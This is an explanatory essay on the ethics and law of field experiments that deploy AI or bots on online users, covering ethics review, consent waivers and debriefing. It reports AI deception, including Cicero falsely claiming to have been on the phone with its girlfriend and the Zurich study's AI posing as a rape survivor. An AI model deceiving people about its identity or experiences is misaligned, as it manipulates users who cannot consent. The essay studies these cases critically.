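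Meta's Cicero is an AI that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and can break their promises. Between August and October 2022, Meta entered it anonymously in 40 games of an online league, against 82 people. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that Cicero scored more than twice the human average. No message sent during the games suggested that an opponent had recognised it as an AI, though one player voiced a suspicion afterwards. The league site's operator supported the research, so Meta had something close to community permission, even though the players didn't know they were facing an AI.

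The Cicero case drew far less anger than GPT-4chan or Koko. The stakes were low, and Diplomacy players expect opponents to lie about their armies, though they may not expect them to lie about whether they are human. *AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which Cicero's server went down for ten minutes. When an opponent asked where it had been, Cicero answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

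Other researchers have sent material to people whose job is to read it. Later sections discuss studies that sent machine-written material to state legislators and patches to Linux kernel maintainers. The Linux study tested human reviewers, and its patches did not depend on a language model. Condom-Tibau and colleagues also mention a field experiment that used Reddit's awards to compare how far people follow artificial agents with how far they follow human peers.

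### Counterspeech on X

The closest precedents for the Zurich study are two experiments in which AI replied to strangers' posts on X, formerly Twitter. Both tested counterspeech, which means replying to hateful posts in the hope that the writer or the audience will reconsider. They took opposite approaches to disclosure.

In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) used an account that identified itself as a bot. For almost four weeks in August and September 2023, their system searched for Polish posts attacking Ukrainian refugees and randomly sorted them into two groups. OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted replies to the posts in one group, using a small library of vetted articles, and the posts in the other group got no reply. The researchers informed a university ethics committee, which supervised the work, and a person checked every reply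 before it went out.

The reviewers rejected 406 of the system's 1,282 draft replies, most often (238 times) because the original post was not hateful. Without the reviewers, almost a fifth of the drafts would have gone to people the system had wrongly classed as spreading hate.

The bot posted 753 replies. Among original posts that gained at least ten further views, those the bot had answered collected 23% fewer likes per view than those it hadn't. The drop was only 8%, and not statistically significant, among posts that gained at least 100 views, and the researchers found no significant effect on posts that were replies to other users. The benefit is therefore uncertain. Posts the bot had answered also drew more replies per view from other users, so the bot may have provoked some of the arguments it was meant to calm. Still, Podolak and colleagues got a measurable result from a live test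 of AI text while telling everyone that the account was a bot. The Zurich researchers' defence, that disclosure would have made their study unfeasible, therefore doesn't hold for live tests in general.

For *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) set up accounts designed to pass for ordinary people. They opened the accounts at least three months ahead, gave them unisex English names, and used them to repost NASA and ESPN and to post about a breathtaking sunset. In June and July 2024, they found 2,778 users who had posted hateful content and randomly assigned each to one of five groups. Users in four groups each received one public reply, which either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences. The reply was either a stock message or written by Meta's Llama 3 for that particular post. The fifth group received no reply. The researchers then tracked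 all the users' posts for two weeks.

An ethics board at LMU Munich had approved the plan, and the researchers checked the tone of each reply by hand. They argued that users consent to public replies by accepting X's terms of service. Facebook's researchers had made nearly the same argument a decade earlier, with the same flaw. Accepting that strangers may reply doesn't imply agreeing to take part in an experiment that collects data for two weeks and uses accounts with false identities. *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* cites this inference from accepted terms to consent as an example of ethical review going wrong by applying a principle mechanically.

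The researchers debriefed their subjects after the experiment, explaining its aims and methods and offering to delete their data. By one estimate, fewer than 30% of papers on such experiments mention a debriefing. Fifteen people opted out. The other 2,664 were not necessarily content, since an unknown number of them presumably never read the message.

The AI replies did not help. The control group wrote an average of nine hateful posts over the two weeks. People who got a stock warning wrote about one fewer, while those who got a warning tailored by the AI wrote about as many as the control group. People who got an AI appeal to empathy were about three percentage points less likely to delete the offending post than people who were left alone.

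These findings are weaker than the title suggests. Bär and colleagues made 18 main comparisons, and the few statistically significant results had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. Chance alone would produce about one false positive in 18 tests, and none of the results would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. It is safer to conclude that the AI replies had no detectable benefit. The researchers suggest that some users recognised the replies as AI-generated and felt deceived. If so, disguising the AI failed both ethically and methodologically, but the experiment had no group that received openly labelled AI replies, so it can't confirm this explanation.

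### Do people object irrationally to A/B tests?

An A/B test randomly assigns users to one of two versions of something and compares the results. Critics of the company experiments usually object that the users never agreed to them. Users accepted terms that few people read, were not told about particular tests, and could not leave a test without leaving the service. Critics also say that companies often measure what is good for the company, as TikTok did with stickiness.

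Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, has made the best-known reply. She argues that a company that doesn't know which of two designs is better for its users could impose one on everyone without needing anyone's consent. If that design is harmful, everyone suffers and the company may never find out. If the company instead gives each design to half of its users, each person still gets a design that the company could have imposed anyway, and everyone may benefit from the result. Meyer calls the tendency to object only to the test the "A/B illusion". People scrutinize the experiment and forget that the alternative is an untested change.

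She also has evidence that people do think this way. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. The director can print it on their badges, hang it on a poster, or try each with half of the patients to see which works better. People tended to find either policy acceptable for everyone but to disapprove of comparing the two.

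In *Critical Condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) disputed how general this aversion to experiments is. They found that people dislike a corporate experiment no more than they dislike its worst option, which would mean that they object to bad treatment rather than to experiments. Meyer's group answered with data in which some participants approved of both options and still rejected the test. Both results can be right, since they may depend on the scenario. The bias, where it exists, undermines only some objections. Someone who accepts randomisation can still object that TikTok measured time spent on the app when it might have measured how many teenagers were distressed.

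Meyer's reply is a good one when the company has to do something, could defensibly apply either option to everyone, and doesn't know which is better. LinkedIn's experiment comes close to meeting all three conditions, because the site has to suggest somebody and nobody knew which contacts were most useful. The Facebook emotion study is less clear. Facebook has to filter the feed somehow, and whether friends' cheerful posts make people miserable was an open question worth answering. But it is hard to imagine Facebook openly launching a news feed that hides happy news, so one arm of the test was never a real option for all users.

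TikTok's backtest fits the argument only at first, when the company could fairly say that it didn't know whether the new system worked. It is much harder to justify keeping 15 million people for up to a year on a version that the company had replaced for safety reasons, in order to learn about engagement. The alleged placebo tool doesn't fit the argument at all. No company could announce that its reset button would do nothing, because a placebo works only on people who believe it is real.

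The same difficulty arises for outsiders who add false personas. Without the Zurich researchers, nobody was going to impose AI comments on r/ChangeMyView, where the moderators had already banned them for everyone. So the researchers can't say that their subjects would have received the treatment untested anyway. They also had no product to improve for their subjects, who could expect to benefit only as members of the public.

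The personas also fail the requirement that each option be acceptable on its own. One test is whether the forum could have adopted the treatment as an open rule. A forum could conceivably allow AI to reply to posts under a label, and if it were undecided, it could run a fair comparison. But no forum could conceivably adopt a rule allowing AI to reply while claiming to be a rape survivor. People who reject an experiment containing that option are objecting to the option itself, not suffering from an illusion about experiments.

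The experiment by Bär and colleagues falls somewhere between these cases. Much of their treatment was acceptable in itself, because anyone on X may tell a stranger that a post is hateful, and a stock reply from a real person would raise little objection. Their accounts claimed no trauma, profession or race. But Meyer's argument can't justify the months those accounts spent posting sunsets and reposts, whose only purpose was to make people believe they were dealing with an ordinary user.

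## Who has to submit such a study for ethics review?

Bär and colleagues had an ethics board's approval for their disguised accounts on X. In the United States, a university team almost always has to submit its study to such a board before posting covertly on a forum, but a company, a nonprofit or a hobbyist spending private money usually doesn't.

### The four tests in the Common Rule

A study needs a board's approval under the Common Rule only if it is research, it involves human subjects, the rule covers whoever is running it, and no exemption applies.

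HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) counts an activity as research if its designers aim to produce generalizable knowledge, whatever the organisation calls it. A company that compares two chatbot sales pitches to see which sells more is learning about its own product, but it is doing research if it sets out to publish a paper on how AI persuades people. A company can do both with the same data, and the definition does little to help classify such cases. The definition also excludes journalism, but only when the work is about specific individuals, as in a profile. A reporter who ran a randomised experiment on 500 forum users could not easily rely on that exclusion.

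Posting a reply to someone and analysing the response makes that person a human subject. Reading their public posts generally doesn't, because data alone makes someone a subject only if it is identifiable and private. Data is private, roughly, if the person could reasonably expect nobody to observe or publish it. If the Zurich researchers had worked under this rule, they could probably have collected a poster's last 100 public comments without involving a board, but posting the AI's reply would have required the board's involvement.

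The definition is less helpful for agent deployments. A human subject is someone "about whom" an investigator obtains information, so a laboratory whose agent emails strangers could argue that it is studying the agent. That argument is plausible if the laboratory records only what the agent sends, but much less so if it counts how many recipients donate or sorts their replies by tone.

The Common Rule covers federally funded research even if it takes place abroad. In *There Oughta Be a Law*, Meyer (2020) counts 16 departments and agencies that had signed the revised version by October 2019. The subjects' location makes no difference, so a Swiss team with no American funding could experiment on thousands of Americans on an American website without coming under the rule.

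Most American universities also review privately funded studies. Each institution that takes federal research money files an assurance, a written promise to follow the rule. The form used to have a box for extending that promise to all of the institution's research, and by Meyer's figures, between 74% and 90% of institutions historically ticked it. HHS decided in 2017 to remove the box, but acknowledged that almost all institutions already required such reviews under their own policies. A privately funded team's duty to submit a study for review therefore usually comes from its employer.

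A university can still avoid reviewing a study if a partner runs it. Federal guidance distinguishes institutions that are "engaged" in research from those that aren't, and a university whose staff only analyse data they can't trace to individuals may not count as engaged. Bit by Bit's *Further commentary* points out that Cornell avoided reviewing the Facebook emotion study this way, although its board had to review virtually all experiments at the university. In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, Grimmelmann (2015) calls the general tactic "IRB laundering", in which a regulated institution hands enough of the work to an unregulated one to avoid both review and consent requirements. He thought the most urgent reform was to stop it.

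### Why covert posting is not a "benign" intervention

The Common Rule exempts some research on people. Surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour can be exempt, but only if the study includes nothing else, so a study that also plants comments doesn't qualify. Research on publicly available information is also exempt, which would cover an analysis of the Reddit archive like Jaidka and Ahmed's. But every part of a study that involves human subjects must fit an exempt category, so researchers can't use this exemption for the reading half of a study if the other half involves posting.

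The closest fit is the exemption for benign behavioural interventions. These must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to cause significant lasting harm, and the researchers must have no reason to think that subjects will find them offensive or embarrassing. HHS gives playing an online game and solving puzzles amid noise as examples. A polite AI comment about rent control might meet all of these conditions, but a false account of rape would not.

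Even the polite comment does not qualify for the exemption, however, because subjects must be adults who agree in advance to both the intervention and the collection of their data. *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), by SACHRP, the committee that advises HHS on research with human subjects, explains that a board's review would add little protection to exempt studies because the risk is low and the advance agreement already respects people's autonomy. Without that agreement, only the low risk remains as a reason to skip review.

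The exemption allows deception if subjects have agreed to be misled. Researchers could recruit forum users, warn them that they won't be told all of the study's purposes, and then show them unlabeled AI comments. If researchers post covertly instead, a covered institution has to send the study to its review board, which must also decide whether to waive consent.

### Four investigators, one experiment

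Suppose four investigators each post AI comments under invented human names on the same forum and analyse the replies. None has asked the users to agree beforehand, so none can use the exemption for benign interventions. The table assumes that only the university team might have federal funding, and it leaves out state law.

| Investigator | Is it research? | Who could require review? | Must a board review it? |
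|---|---|---|---|
| University team | Yes | The federal funder or the university | Yes |
| AI company | Yes, if it seeks general findings; probably not if it is tuning a product | Only the company itself | No |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Usually, since it tests models to inform others | Only the nonprofit itself | No |
| Hobbyist | Sometimes | Nobody | No |

Small changes in the facts can move an investigator to a different row. The hobbyist who runs the same study for a university thesis becomes a university investigator, because the rule includes students. An evaluator that takes a federal grant for the study comes under the rule. The rule also covers the Department of Commerce, which has signed it. The department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, so the center would need a board's approval to run a persuasion experiment on the public unless an exemption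 or a special waiver applied. *Citizen Scientists as Human Subjects* adds that privately funded studies need review if they collect data for products that the Food and Drug Administration regulates, which might include a trial of a chatbot sold as a medical treatment.

Investigators in the last three rows can ask for a review anyway. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported in 2025 that a review board had approved their four-week trial of ChatGPT with almost 1,000 participants. According to Meyer, Microsoft and Fitbit have sent some of their projects to outside boards and reviewed most of the others internally. An internal panel is better than no review, but the company chooses its members and can ignore their advice. The federal rule doesn't require a privately funded company or evaluator to disclose who, if anyone, reviewed a persuasion study or an agent trial.

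A hobbyist would find it harder to get a review. *The Need for IRB Leadership to Address the New Ethical Challenges*, which is about portable brain scanners, suggests that researchers outside universities work with a university that has an ethics board, or hire a commercial board. It adds that many academic boards already struggle with their volume of reviews and may have decided not to take on outsiders.

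### Does Maryland law reach private companies?

Maryland removed the funding condition in 2002. FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*, current as of January 2025, bars anyone from conducting research on a human subject unless they follow the federal regulations. This applies to all such research, even if a federal provision would exclude it from those regulations. The Maryland Attorney General says the law applies to all research conducted in the state, regardless of funding source.

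In September 2014 Grimmelmann, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, and his colleague Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that Facebook's emotion study had broken this law. They made the same charge against OkCupid, a dating site that had deliberately suggested incompatible people to one another. According to MediaPost, they urged the state's attorney general, Doug Gansler, to seek a court order against further experiments without informed consent. Facebook replied that neither the Common Rule nor the Maryland law applied to research "conducted under these circumstances". CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies* reported that Gansler promised only to look into it.

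The best objection is that product testing isn't "research". Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* argued that Facebook had been trying to improve its product rather than contribute to generalizable knowledge. It warned that, on Grimmelmann's reading, a blog would need a review board to test which of two headlines drew more clicks.

Grimmelmann seems right that private funding is no defence, since the statute is nearly explicit on this point. But Maryland adopted the federal definition of research, so Techdirt's headline test would probably stay legal. The Facebook study is harder for Techdirt to defend, because two academics helped design it and it appeared in a scientific journal as evidence about human emotions in general. An AI company that ran a persuasion experiment to publish a paper would be even more likely to fall under the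 statute, because it could hardly claim that it was only adjusting a product.

Maryland's attorney general may seek an injunction to prevent unlawful research, but this does little about an experiment that has already ended. Under the 2005 text in Justia's *Maryland Health*, the office may not duplicate federal enforcement, or sue if a federal agency has decided that no investigation is warranted. It is also unclear whether a study run from California on forum users in Baltimore takes place "in Maryland". No court ruling on any of this has come to light.

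A lesser-known provision of the law requires review boards to give their minutes, with confidential parts removed, to anyone who asks. This may be more useful to forum users, because moderators who discovered an experiment approved in Maryland could find out what the board had discussed.

### Binding and advisory committees

An American review board can approve a study, demand changes or reject it, and a covered institution may not start the study without the board's approval. The Zurich committee could only advise, partly because of the subject of the research. Switzerland's Human Research Act requires permission from a cantonal ethics committee for research on diseases and on the structure and function of the human body. Most social science falls outside the act, and universities set up their own committees for it.

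The United Kingdom also requires ethics review by law for some medical research, such as trials of new drugs. For most social science, universities and research funders require it as a matter of policy. A researcher who ignored the university's committee would risk a job or a grant, but wouldn't usually be breaking a law on research ethics.

Sweden is much stricter. Its Ethical Review Act of 2003 requires approval from a national authority for research that uses a method meant to affect people physically or psychologically, or that handles sensitive personal data such as ethnic origin or political opinions. The Reddit experiment would seem to meet both conditions if it had been run in Sweden. Deliberately doing such research without approval is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Companies would need approval as well, since the act isn't limited to universities.

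These differences matter most when an investigator leaves after the review, as the University of Zurich says the lead researcher in the Reddit case did. In the United States, a board's approval allows research at a particular institution, so an investigator who moves to another university would normally need that university's approval. An investigator who leaves to work alone with private money may not need anyone's approval. Quitting can therefore have the same effect as IRB laundering, without requiring a partner. In Britain, a committee's power over someone who has resigned depends mostly on the funder's terms. In Sweden, the legal duty would remain because it applies to the research, and changing the organisation responsible for a project would presumably require a new decision.

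### Why boards approve studies that cause outrage

Ethics boards mostly review a study's plan. When researchers write their own materials, the plan can include every word that subjects will read, but a language model writes its comments after the board has approved the study. The Zurich committee could not have read the comments in advance, which helps explain Hurst's remark that she might not have foreseen the false therapist either.

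*Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* describes ethics review as too often a "box-checking exercise", in which researchers apply checklists built for laboratory studies to live platforms. It cites an experiment in which public fact-checking replies, with no debriefing, increased both toxicity and the sharing of misinformation, and nothing on a standard form would have prompted a reviewer to expect that. Boards also seldom publish the reasons for their decisions, so other researchers learn that a design passed but not what worried the reviewers.

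Some of the trouble is in the Common Rule itself. A board needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are nonscientific and one from outside the institution, but none of them has to know how an online forum works. The board may not count the possible long-range effects of applying the findings as a research risk, so it can't reject a persuasion study on the grounds that propagandists might copy the method. That limit is reasonable, since otherwise a board could block research for its politics. Expedited review is harder to defend for studies on live platforms. If a study fits a category on an HHS list and seems to pose minimal risk, a single reviewer can approve it but can't reject it, and by default it needs no annual review afterward.

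Still, better procedures would not have fixed everything in Zurich, where the researchers disregarded much of the committee's advice.

### Reform, and the objections to it

Reformers have long proposed requiring ethics review for more studies. In 2011 HHS suggested that institutions receiving federal money for human research should apply the Common Rule to all their human research. By 2015 it had narrowed the proposal to clinical trials, and in 2017 it dropped the idea. Neither version would have covered a company with no federal funding. *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014) reports the prevailing objection to covering all research on people, which is that it would be cumbersome and impractical to enforce, particularly as most of the added studies would pose little risk.

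Enforcement is already limited. Meyer notes that the federal Office for Human Research Protections closed 15 compliance evaluations in 2016 and only four from 2017 to late 2019. The office's director, Molly Klote, lost her job in July 2025 after six months. Defino (2025) reports in *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule* that she had just arranged for a new staff member to study parts of the 2018 rule that she thought lacked evidence.

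The US government may loosen the rule. *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards* (Butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid, 2026) reports that HHS plans more exceptions to board review and lower standards for informed consent. The source is an activist newsletter hostile to the administration, so its details should be treated with caution. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described the 2018 version as the current rule. If a new exemption no longer required participants to agree in advance to mild interventions, universities could do some covert posting without ethics review.

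The University of Zurich, by contrast, has promised to consult online communities. This would put the committee in touch with people who know the forum, but it would also slow research and could give moderators a veto over studies of their own conduct. An audit of whether moderators remove AI comments fairly would be nearly worthless if they knew it was coming. If review becomes too slow, researchers also have more reason to find a partner that doesn't need review. Metcalf and Crawford (2017), in *The emerging ethics divide*, observed that the poor fit between data science and the older rules had already led some researchers to reject ethics regulation outright.

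American boards could do a lot with their existing powers. They may invite outside experts, such as a former moderator, though these experts can't vote. They may demand changes to a study before approving it, such as a ban on invented professions and traumas, and ask to see a hundred sample comments. They may send someone to observe the research, which for an AI system could mean reading the first day's output before the second day begins. These steps would add days rather than months, and a board could reserve them for studies that post machine-written text to people who haven't agreed to receive it.

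If the University of Zurich's account is right, its promised reform would not have stopped the Reddit experiment, because the lead researcher had already left when the first comment was posted.

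## When can researchers proceed without consent?

The usual argument for letting an ethics board waive consent is that some useful and nearly harmless research would otherwise be impossible. Sen and colleagues note that proceeding without consent is defensible when the public interest is at stake, or when asking is impossible and taking part doesn't interfere with a person's autonomy. The Common Rule is narrower, because a strong public interest alone is never enough for a waiver.

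### The five conditions for a waiver

Under HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board must find and document that a study meets all five conditions. Older guidance lists only four because the 2018 revision added the condition about identifiable data. The conditions are short and vaguely worded. The most useful guide to them is a 2008 letter from the advisory committee SACHRP to the head of HHS, although it is only advice.

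The research must involve no more than minimal risk, measured against the risks of daily life. SACHRP takes "daily life" to mean that of an average person in the general population, so researchers couldn't defend a cruel comment by showing that cruel comments are already common on the forum. A board should still consider who the subjects are when it estimates the harm, since a comment that most people would ignore could badly upset someone with a history of abuse.

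The research must also be impracticable without the waiver. SACHRP stresses that difficulty in getting consent isn't enough to meet this test. It accepts that telling people the purpose of a study may bias the results, or that a sample of people who agree may be skewed, but it doesn't accept convenience, cost or speed as sufficient reasons. However, SACHRP's letter applies the test to the research "as it has been defined in the protocol", so how a team defines its question can determine whether it needs a waiver. A team studying how persuasive AI is could recruit volunteers, but if it defines its question as how persuasive undisclosed AI is among people who don't know they are in a study, it needs a waiver by definition.

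If a study uses private information that identifies people, it must be impracticable to use the information without the identifiers.

The waiver must not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare, which covers more than the risk of injury or distress. SACHRP advises boards to check whether another law gives people a right to be asked, and whether the subjects would generally object if they knew about the waiver and its purpose. One of its examples is research on placentas, which have a special meaning in some cultures. Studying them without consent might not physically injure anyone, but members of those cultures could still feel wronged.

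Finally, researchers must give subjects further relevant information afterwards "whenever appropriate". This debriefing requirement is weak because a board must consider it for each study but can decide that it isn't needed. SACHRP says, however, that the condition is meant for cases such as deception research.

### Hurst's stricter checks

Samia Hurst, the Geneva bioethicist who commented on the Zurich experiment, told Horizons she would ask whether the risks are like those of daily life, whether another scientific method could answer the question, and whether the expected knowledge justifies going without consent. Researchers would then have to tell their subjects about the study as soon as possible, explain why they hadn't asked for consent, and let them withdraw their data. She would also require the community's permission, a rule originally meant for research in rural communities.

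Her checks on risk and on other methods closely match the federal conditions, but the rest go further. An American board weighs the risks of every study against the importance of the knowledge it may produce. It does not have to decide whether that knowledge justifies waiving consent, so a trivial study can get a waiver if it is harmless enough. The federal conditions also don't mention withdrawing data or asking moderators, and a board can consider whether subjects would object without talking to any of them.

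Hurst has a different view of what researchers owe people. In this view, people who take part in a study are providing a service, so they are entitled to know about it even if the risk is low.

### An experiment with Reddit awards

The Zurich experiment is easy to condemn, so a milder experiment is a better test of the conditions. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave awards to Reddit users to see whether encouragement from a bot affects people differently from encouragement from a human.

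The researchers' software searched for recent posts and comments on 12 general-interest forums, such as r/books, r/frugal and r/lifehacks. They avoided forums about politics, mental health and self-help. A word filter removed posts on sensitive topics, and GPT-4 then checked the rest for subjects such as trauma, bereavement and serious illness. This left 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users, and the researchers randomly assigned these to nine groups.

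In eight of the nine groups, each post's author received a one-dollar award, which appears as a badge on the post, and a private message of up to 100 characters. The ninth group received nothing. The sender was either an account that called itself a bot ("I'm a bot, beep boop") or one that looked human. In the message, the sender praised the author's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said the post had won a lottery. Reddit no longer let outside software give awards automatically, so the researchers used a program that clicked the buttons in a web browser as a person would.

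AI helped choose the subjects but didn't write anything they read. The messages were fixed phrases. The researchers had considered asking GPT-4 to write a public comment to accompany each award, but its attempts were generic and repetitive, and they worried about a bad reaction.

Award recipients were no more active afterwards than the control group. People who had won the bot's lottery wrote less over the next 12 hours, but this could easily be due to chance, because Oda and colleagues tested many comparisons without making the correction they had planned. The clearest result was that people were more likely to reply to the apparent human than to the bot.

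The London School of Economics had approved the design. The researchers did not ask for consent, and they acknowledged "a mild form of deception", since the human-looking account was also automated and the praise was unrelated to what the person had written. The study ran from April 2025, the month the Zurich scandal broke, to January 2026.

### How the two experiments fare

The Common Rule probably didn't apply to either study, but its conditions are still a useful test. The table lists a verdict on each experiment as the researchers ran it.

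| Check | Required by | AI comments on r/ChangeMyView | Reddit awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Both | Fails | Passes |
| No practicable alternative | Both | Arguable | Arguable |
| Identifiers needed | Common Rule | Passes, if it applies | Probably passes |
| No harm to rights and welfare | Common Rule | Fails | Arguable |
| Knowledge worth the waiver | Hurst | Arguable | Arguable |
| Information afterwards, where appropriate | Common Rule | Arguable | Arguable |
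| Prompt debriefing with an opt-out | Hurst | Fails | Fails |
| Community permission | Hurst | Fails | Fails |

The University of Zurich called the risks of its experiment minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed, writing in comments quoted by Retraction Watch that deceiving people in online communities without their consent "is not 'low risk'" and that the reaction on the forum showed harm. Hurst said that subjects could have felt humiliated or been distressed by something the AI wrote. A board has to judge the whole study. The university's view would be reasonable for a plain comment about tax policy, but this study also included the AI posing as a rape survivor in reply to a post about sexual violence. Oda and colleagues took care to avoid posts like that, and a dollar badge with a line of praise is ordinary on Reddit.

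Whether either team had an alternative depends on what it wanted to learn. Labelling the comments would have spoiled the Zurich experiment, but researchers can learn a lot about AI persuasion with consent, even when the persuasion is unpleasant. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four studies in which participants knew they were talking to an AI, agreed beforehand, and were warned that some information might be inaccurate. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes a tool that gets closer to a live forum by showing participants invented posts and comments inside Reddit's real interface, while stopping their votes and replies from reaching the site. That tool came too late for the Zurich team, and neither method would show how members of r/ChangeMyView treat a stranger they believe is a fellow member. A waiver of consent is therefore defensible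 for that narrow question, but not for the general question of whether AI can persuade people.

Oda and colleagues could have recruited Reddit users for a long study of their activity and sent the awards weeks later, when most participants had stopped thinking about the study. This would have been slower and more expensive, but SACHRP doesn't accept either as a reason to skip consent. However, volunteers who know they are being watched might post more carefully, and even a small change could hide effects as weak as these.

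The condition on identifiers hardly restricts either study. Both teams needed usernames to connect a treatment with what the person did next. According to *How Far Did They Go?*, demographic profiling was among the main objections to the Zurich experiment, but the condition hardly applies to it because the researchers built the profiles from public posts. Oda and colleagues did collect private information when people sent messages to the award accounts, but they needed to know who sent each message because replies were one of the things they measured.

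On r/ChangeMyView, the ban on AI comments was about as clear a sign that the subjects would object as a review board could get without asking them. The ban would have been a problem even if the study had invented no identities. Nobody knows whether the people who received the awards would have objected. Reddit users are used to labelled bots, and most would probably not mind learning that a compliment was automatic, but some of those who wrote a friendly reply to the human-looking account might feel a little foolish.

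It was reasonable to expect both studies to teach something. Evidence about covert AI persuasion on real forums was scarce, and randomly assigning AI conditions was a sound way to test whether profiling helps. An earlier experiment had found that anonymous Reddit awards made people more active, so it was fair, if not urgent, to ask whether awards from bots do the same. Null results don't count against a study here, because Hurst's check concerns what researchers expect to learn. They do matter when deciding whether to continue a study. Oda and colleagues concluded that collecting more data would be ethically problematic, since the awards didn't seem to benefit anyone.

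Neither team reports getting permission from moderators. A board applying the federal conditions should have refused the Zurich experiment but could reasonably have approved the award study. Both studies fail Hurst's checks as run, but the researchers could easily have fixed the award study by asking the moderators of 12 forums for permission and writing to the recipients afterwards.

### Why debriefing often fails online

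Debriefing is fairly easy in a survey or laboratory because the subjects are still there. In the conspiracy studies, everyone the AI had tried to mislead had to complete a structured correction before leaving. Debriefing is harder on a live platform, where some subjects delete their accounts and others stop logging in or ignore messages from strangers.

Researchers can lose their accounts too. Reddit banned the accounts used in the Zurich study, so the researchers lost the obvious way to message the people those accounts had argued with. A shadow ban, which hides an account's activity from everyone but its owner, is worse in one respect, because researchers might send hundreds of debriefings without realising that nobody can see them. About six months into the award experiment, Reddit shadow-banned two of the human-looking accounts.

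Readers are harder to reach than people who post, because someone who reads a comment without voting or replying leaves no trace that an outside researcher can follow. Only a public notice could inform these readers, preferably one attached to the comment itself. Sen and colleagues note that guidelines for internet research acknowledge such limits in large or anonymous studies.

These difficulties don't explain how little debriefing either team did. The Zurich researchers approached the moderators to start a "debrief" with the community (BGR, *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment On Redditors*), but there is no sign that they wrote to the posters they had profiled or offered to delete their data.

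Oda and colleagues did not debrief people individually either. They argue that private messages would not work because Reddit users see so much content that they are unlikely to remember the award. Instead, they planned to post on r/all when the study came out, describing the experiment, listing the accounts and linking to the paper.

This is a poor substitute. The researchers had already sent a private message to every subject outside the control group, and many had replied, so at least those people had noticed. Subjects who had forgotten the award might find the news less interesting, but the researchers could still message them. r/all is a feed of popular posts from across Reddit, so a notice about a small experiment would have to become popular before many people saw it there. Someone who received an award in April 2025 would have waited at least eight months for this notice, and the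 plan gave them no way to withdraw their data.

A better argument for staying silent is that disclosure can hurt people. SACHRP recognises that contacting people may cause psychological or social harm, and treats this as a possible reason for not seeking consent. Telling people after the study can also harm them. Someone who took comfort from a reply that seemed to come from a fellow survivor may be worse off for learning that an AI wrote it.

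But if this excused researchers from debriefing, they would have the least duty to admit the deceptions that hurt people most. It makes more sense for a board to consider the possible distress before the study starts. If learning the truth would distress subjects, the study probably poses more than minimal risk, and the board shouldn't grant the waiver. If the truth would only surprise them, as with the awards, researchers have little reason to withhold it.

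### Do terms of service or public posts count as consent?

Some researchers argue that they don't need a waiver because their subjects already consented by accepting the platform's terms of service. Facebook's researchers relied on this argument, as did Bär and colleagues, who replied to hateful posts on X.

Accepting a platform's terms of service does not meet the Common Rule's standards for consent, as set out by HHS. People must have enough opportunity to discuss the study and consider whether to take part. The explanation must begin with the key facts that would help them decide, and it must cover the study's purpose, procedures, expected duration and any foreseeable risks. People must be free to stop without losing anything they would otherwise be entitled to. The consent form may not contain language that makes them appear to give up legal rights, but terms of service routinely limit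 a company's liability.

A board can approve a shortened form of consent that omits some of this, such as the purpose of the study. The board can't drop the opportunity to consider whether to take part, the key facts or the ban on signing away rights, so terms of service still don't qualify. If a board waives consent altogether, the terms are relevant at most as evidence of what users expect, such as replies from strangers, which could help the board judge the risk.

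The argument that posts are public is stronger, but only for research that just reads them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which analyses Reddit posts about teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, reports that the researchers' institution did not consider the work human-subjects research because the material was public and the researchers had no direct contact with users. The second reason would no longer apply once a researcher posted a reply.

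*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) also studied public Reddit posts, with a board's approval and without interacting with anyone or releasing AI-generated text. Both teams paraphrased what people had written and left out usernames, because people who post in public still have some expectations of privacy. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView make a similar distinction between observing people and intervening. One told Retraction Watch that manipulating members "rather than simply observing data" was unacceptable.

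A covert experiment on a large forum may well include children. The researchers in the chatbot study could only infer which posters were teenagers, and a covert experimenter has no better way to check age. The Common Rule requires boards to add safeguards for children, but researchers can't easily provide them without knowing which subjects are children.

### What users find acceptable

A waiver depends partly on whether subjects would object, so it helps to ask people like them. *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* (Straub et al.) surveyed 499 American adults who regularly used Facebook, X or Reddit. The participants came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research.

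The respondents read short descriptions of four published experiments and rated each on a five-point scale from completely unacceptable to completely acceptable. The treatments included private messages about accuracy, public replies to racist posts, and encouragement to subscribe to particular news sources. On average, respondents found the experiments somewhat acceptable. Liberals rated them 0.37 points higher than conservatives.

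The respondents also rated how much nine features of a study affected their level of concern. Subjects' awareness of the study ranked highest, with 38.3% calling it extremely important, compared with 21.2% for the type of data, 16.1% for the number of users and 11.2% for the length of data collection. Although respondents put awareness first in principle, they were fairly relaxed about particular experiments, perhaps because they thought these experiments harmless or because they care less about a principle when they see a study with a worthy aim.

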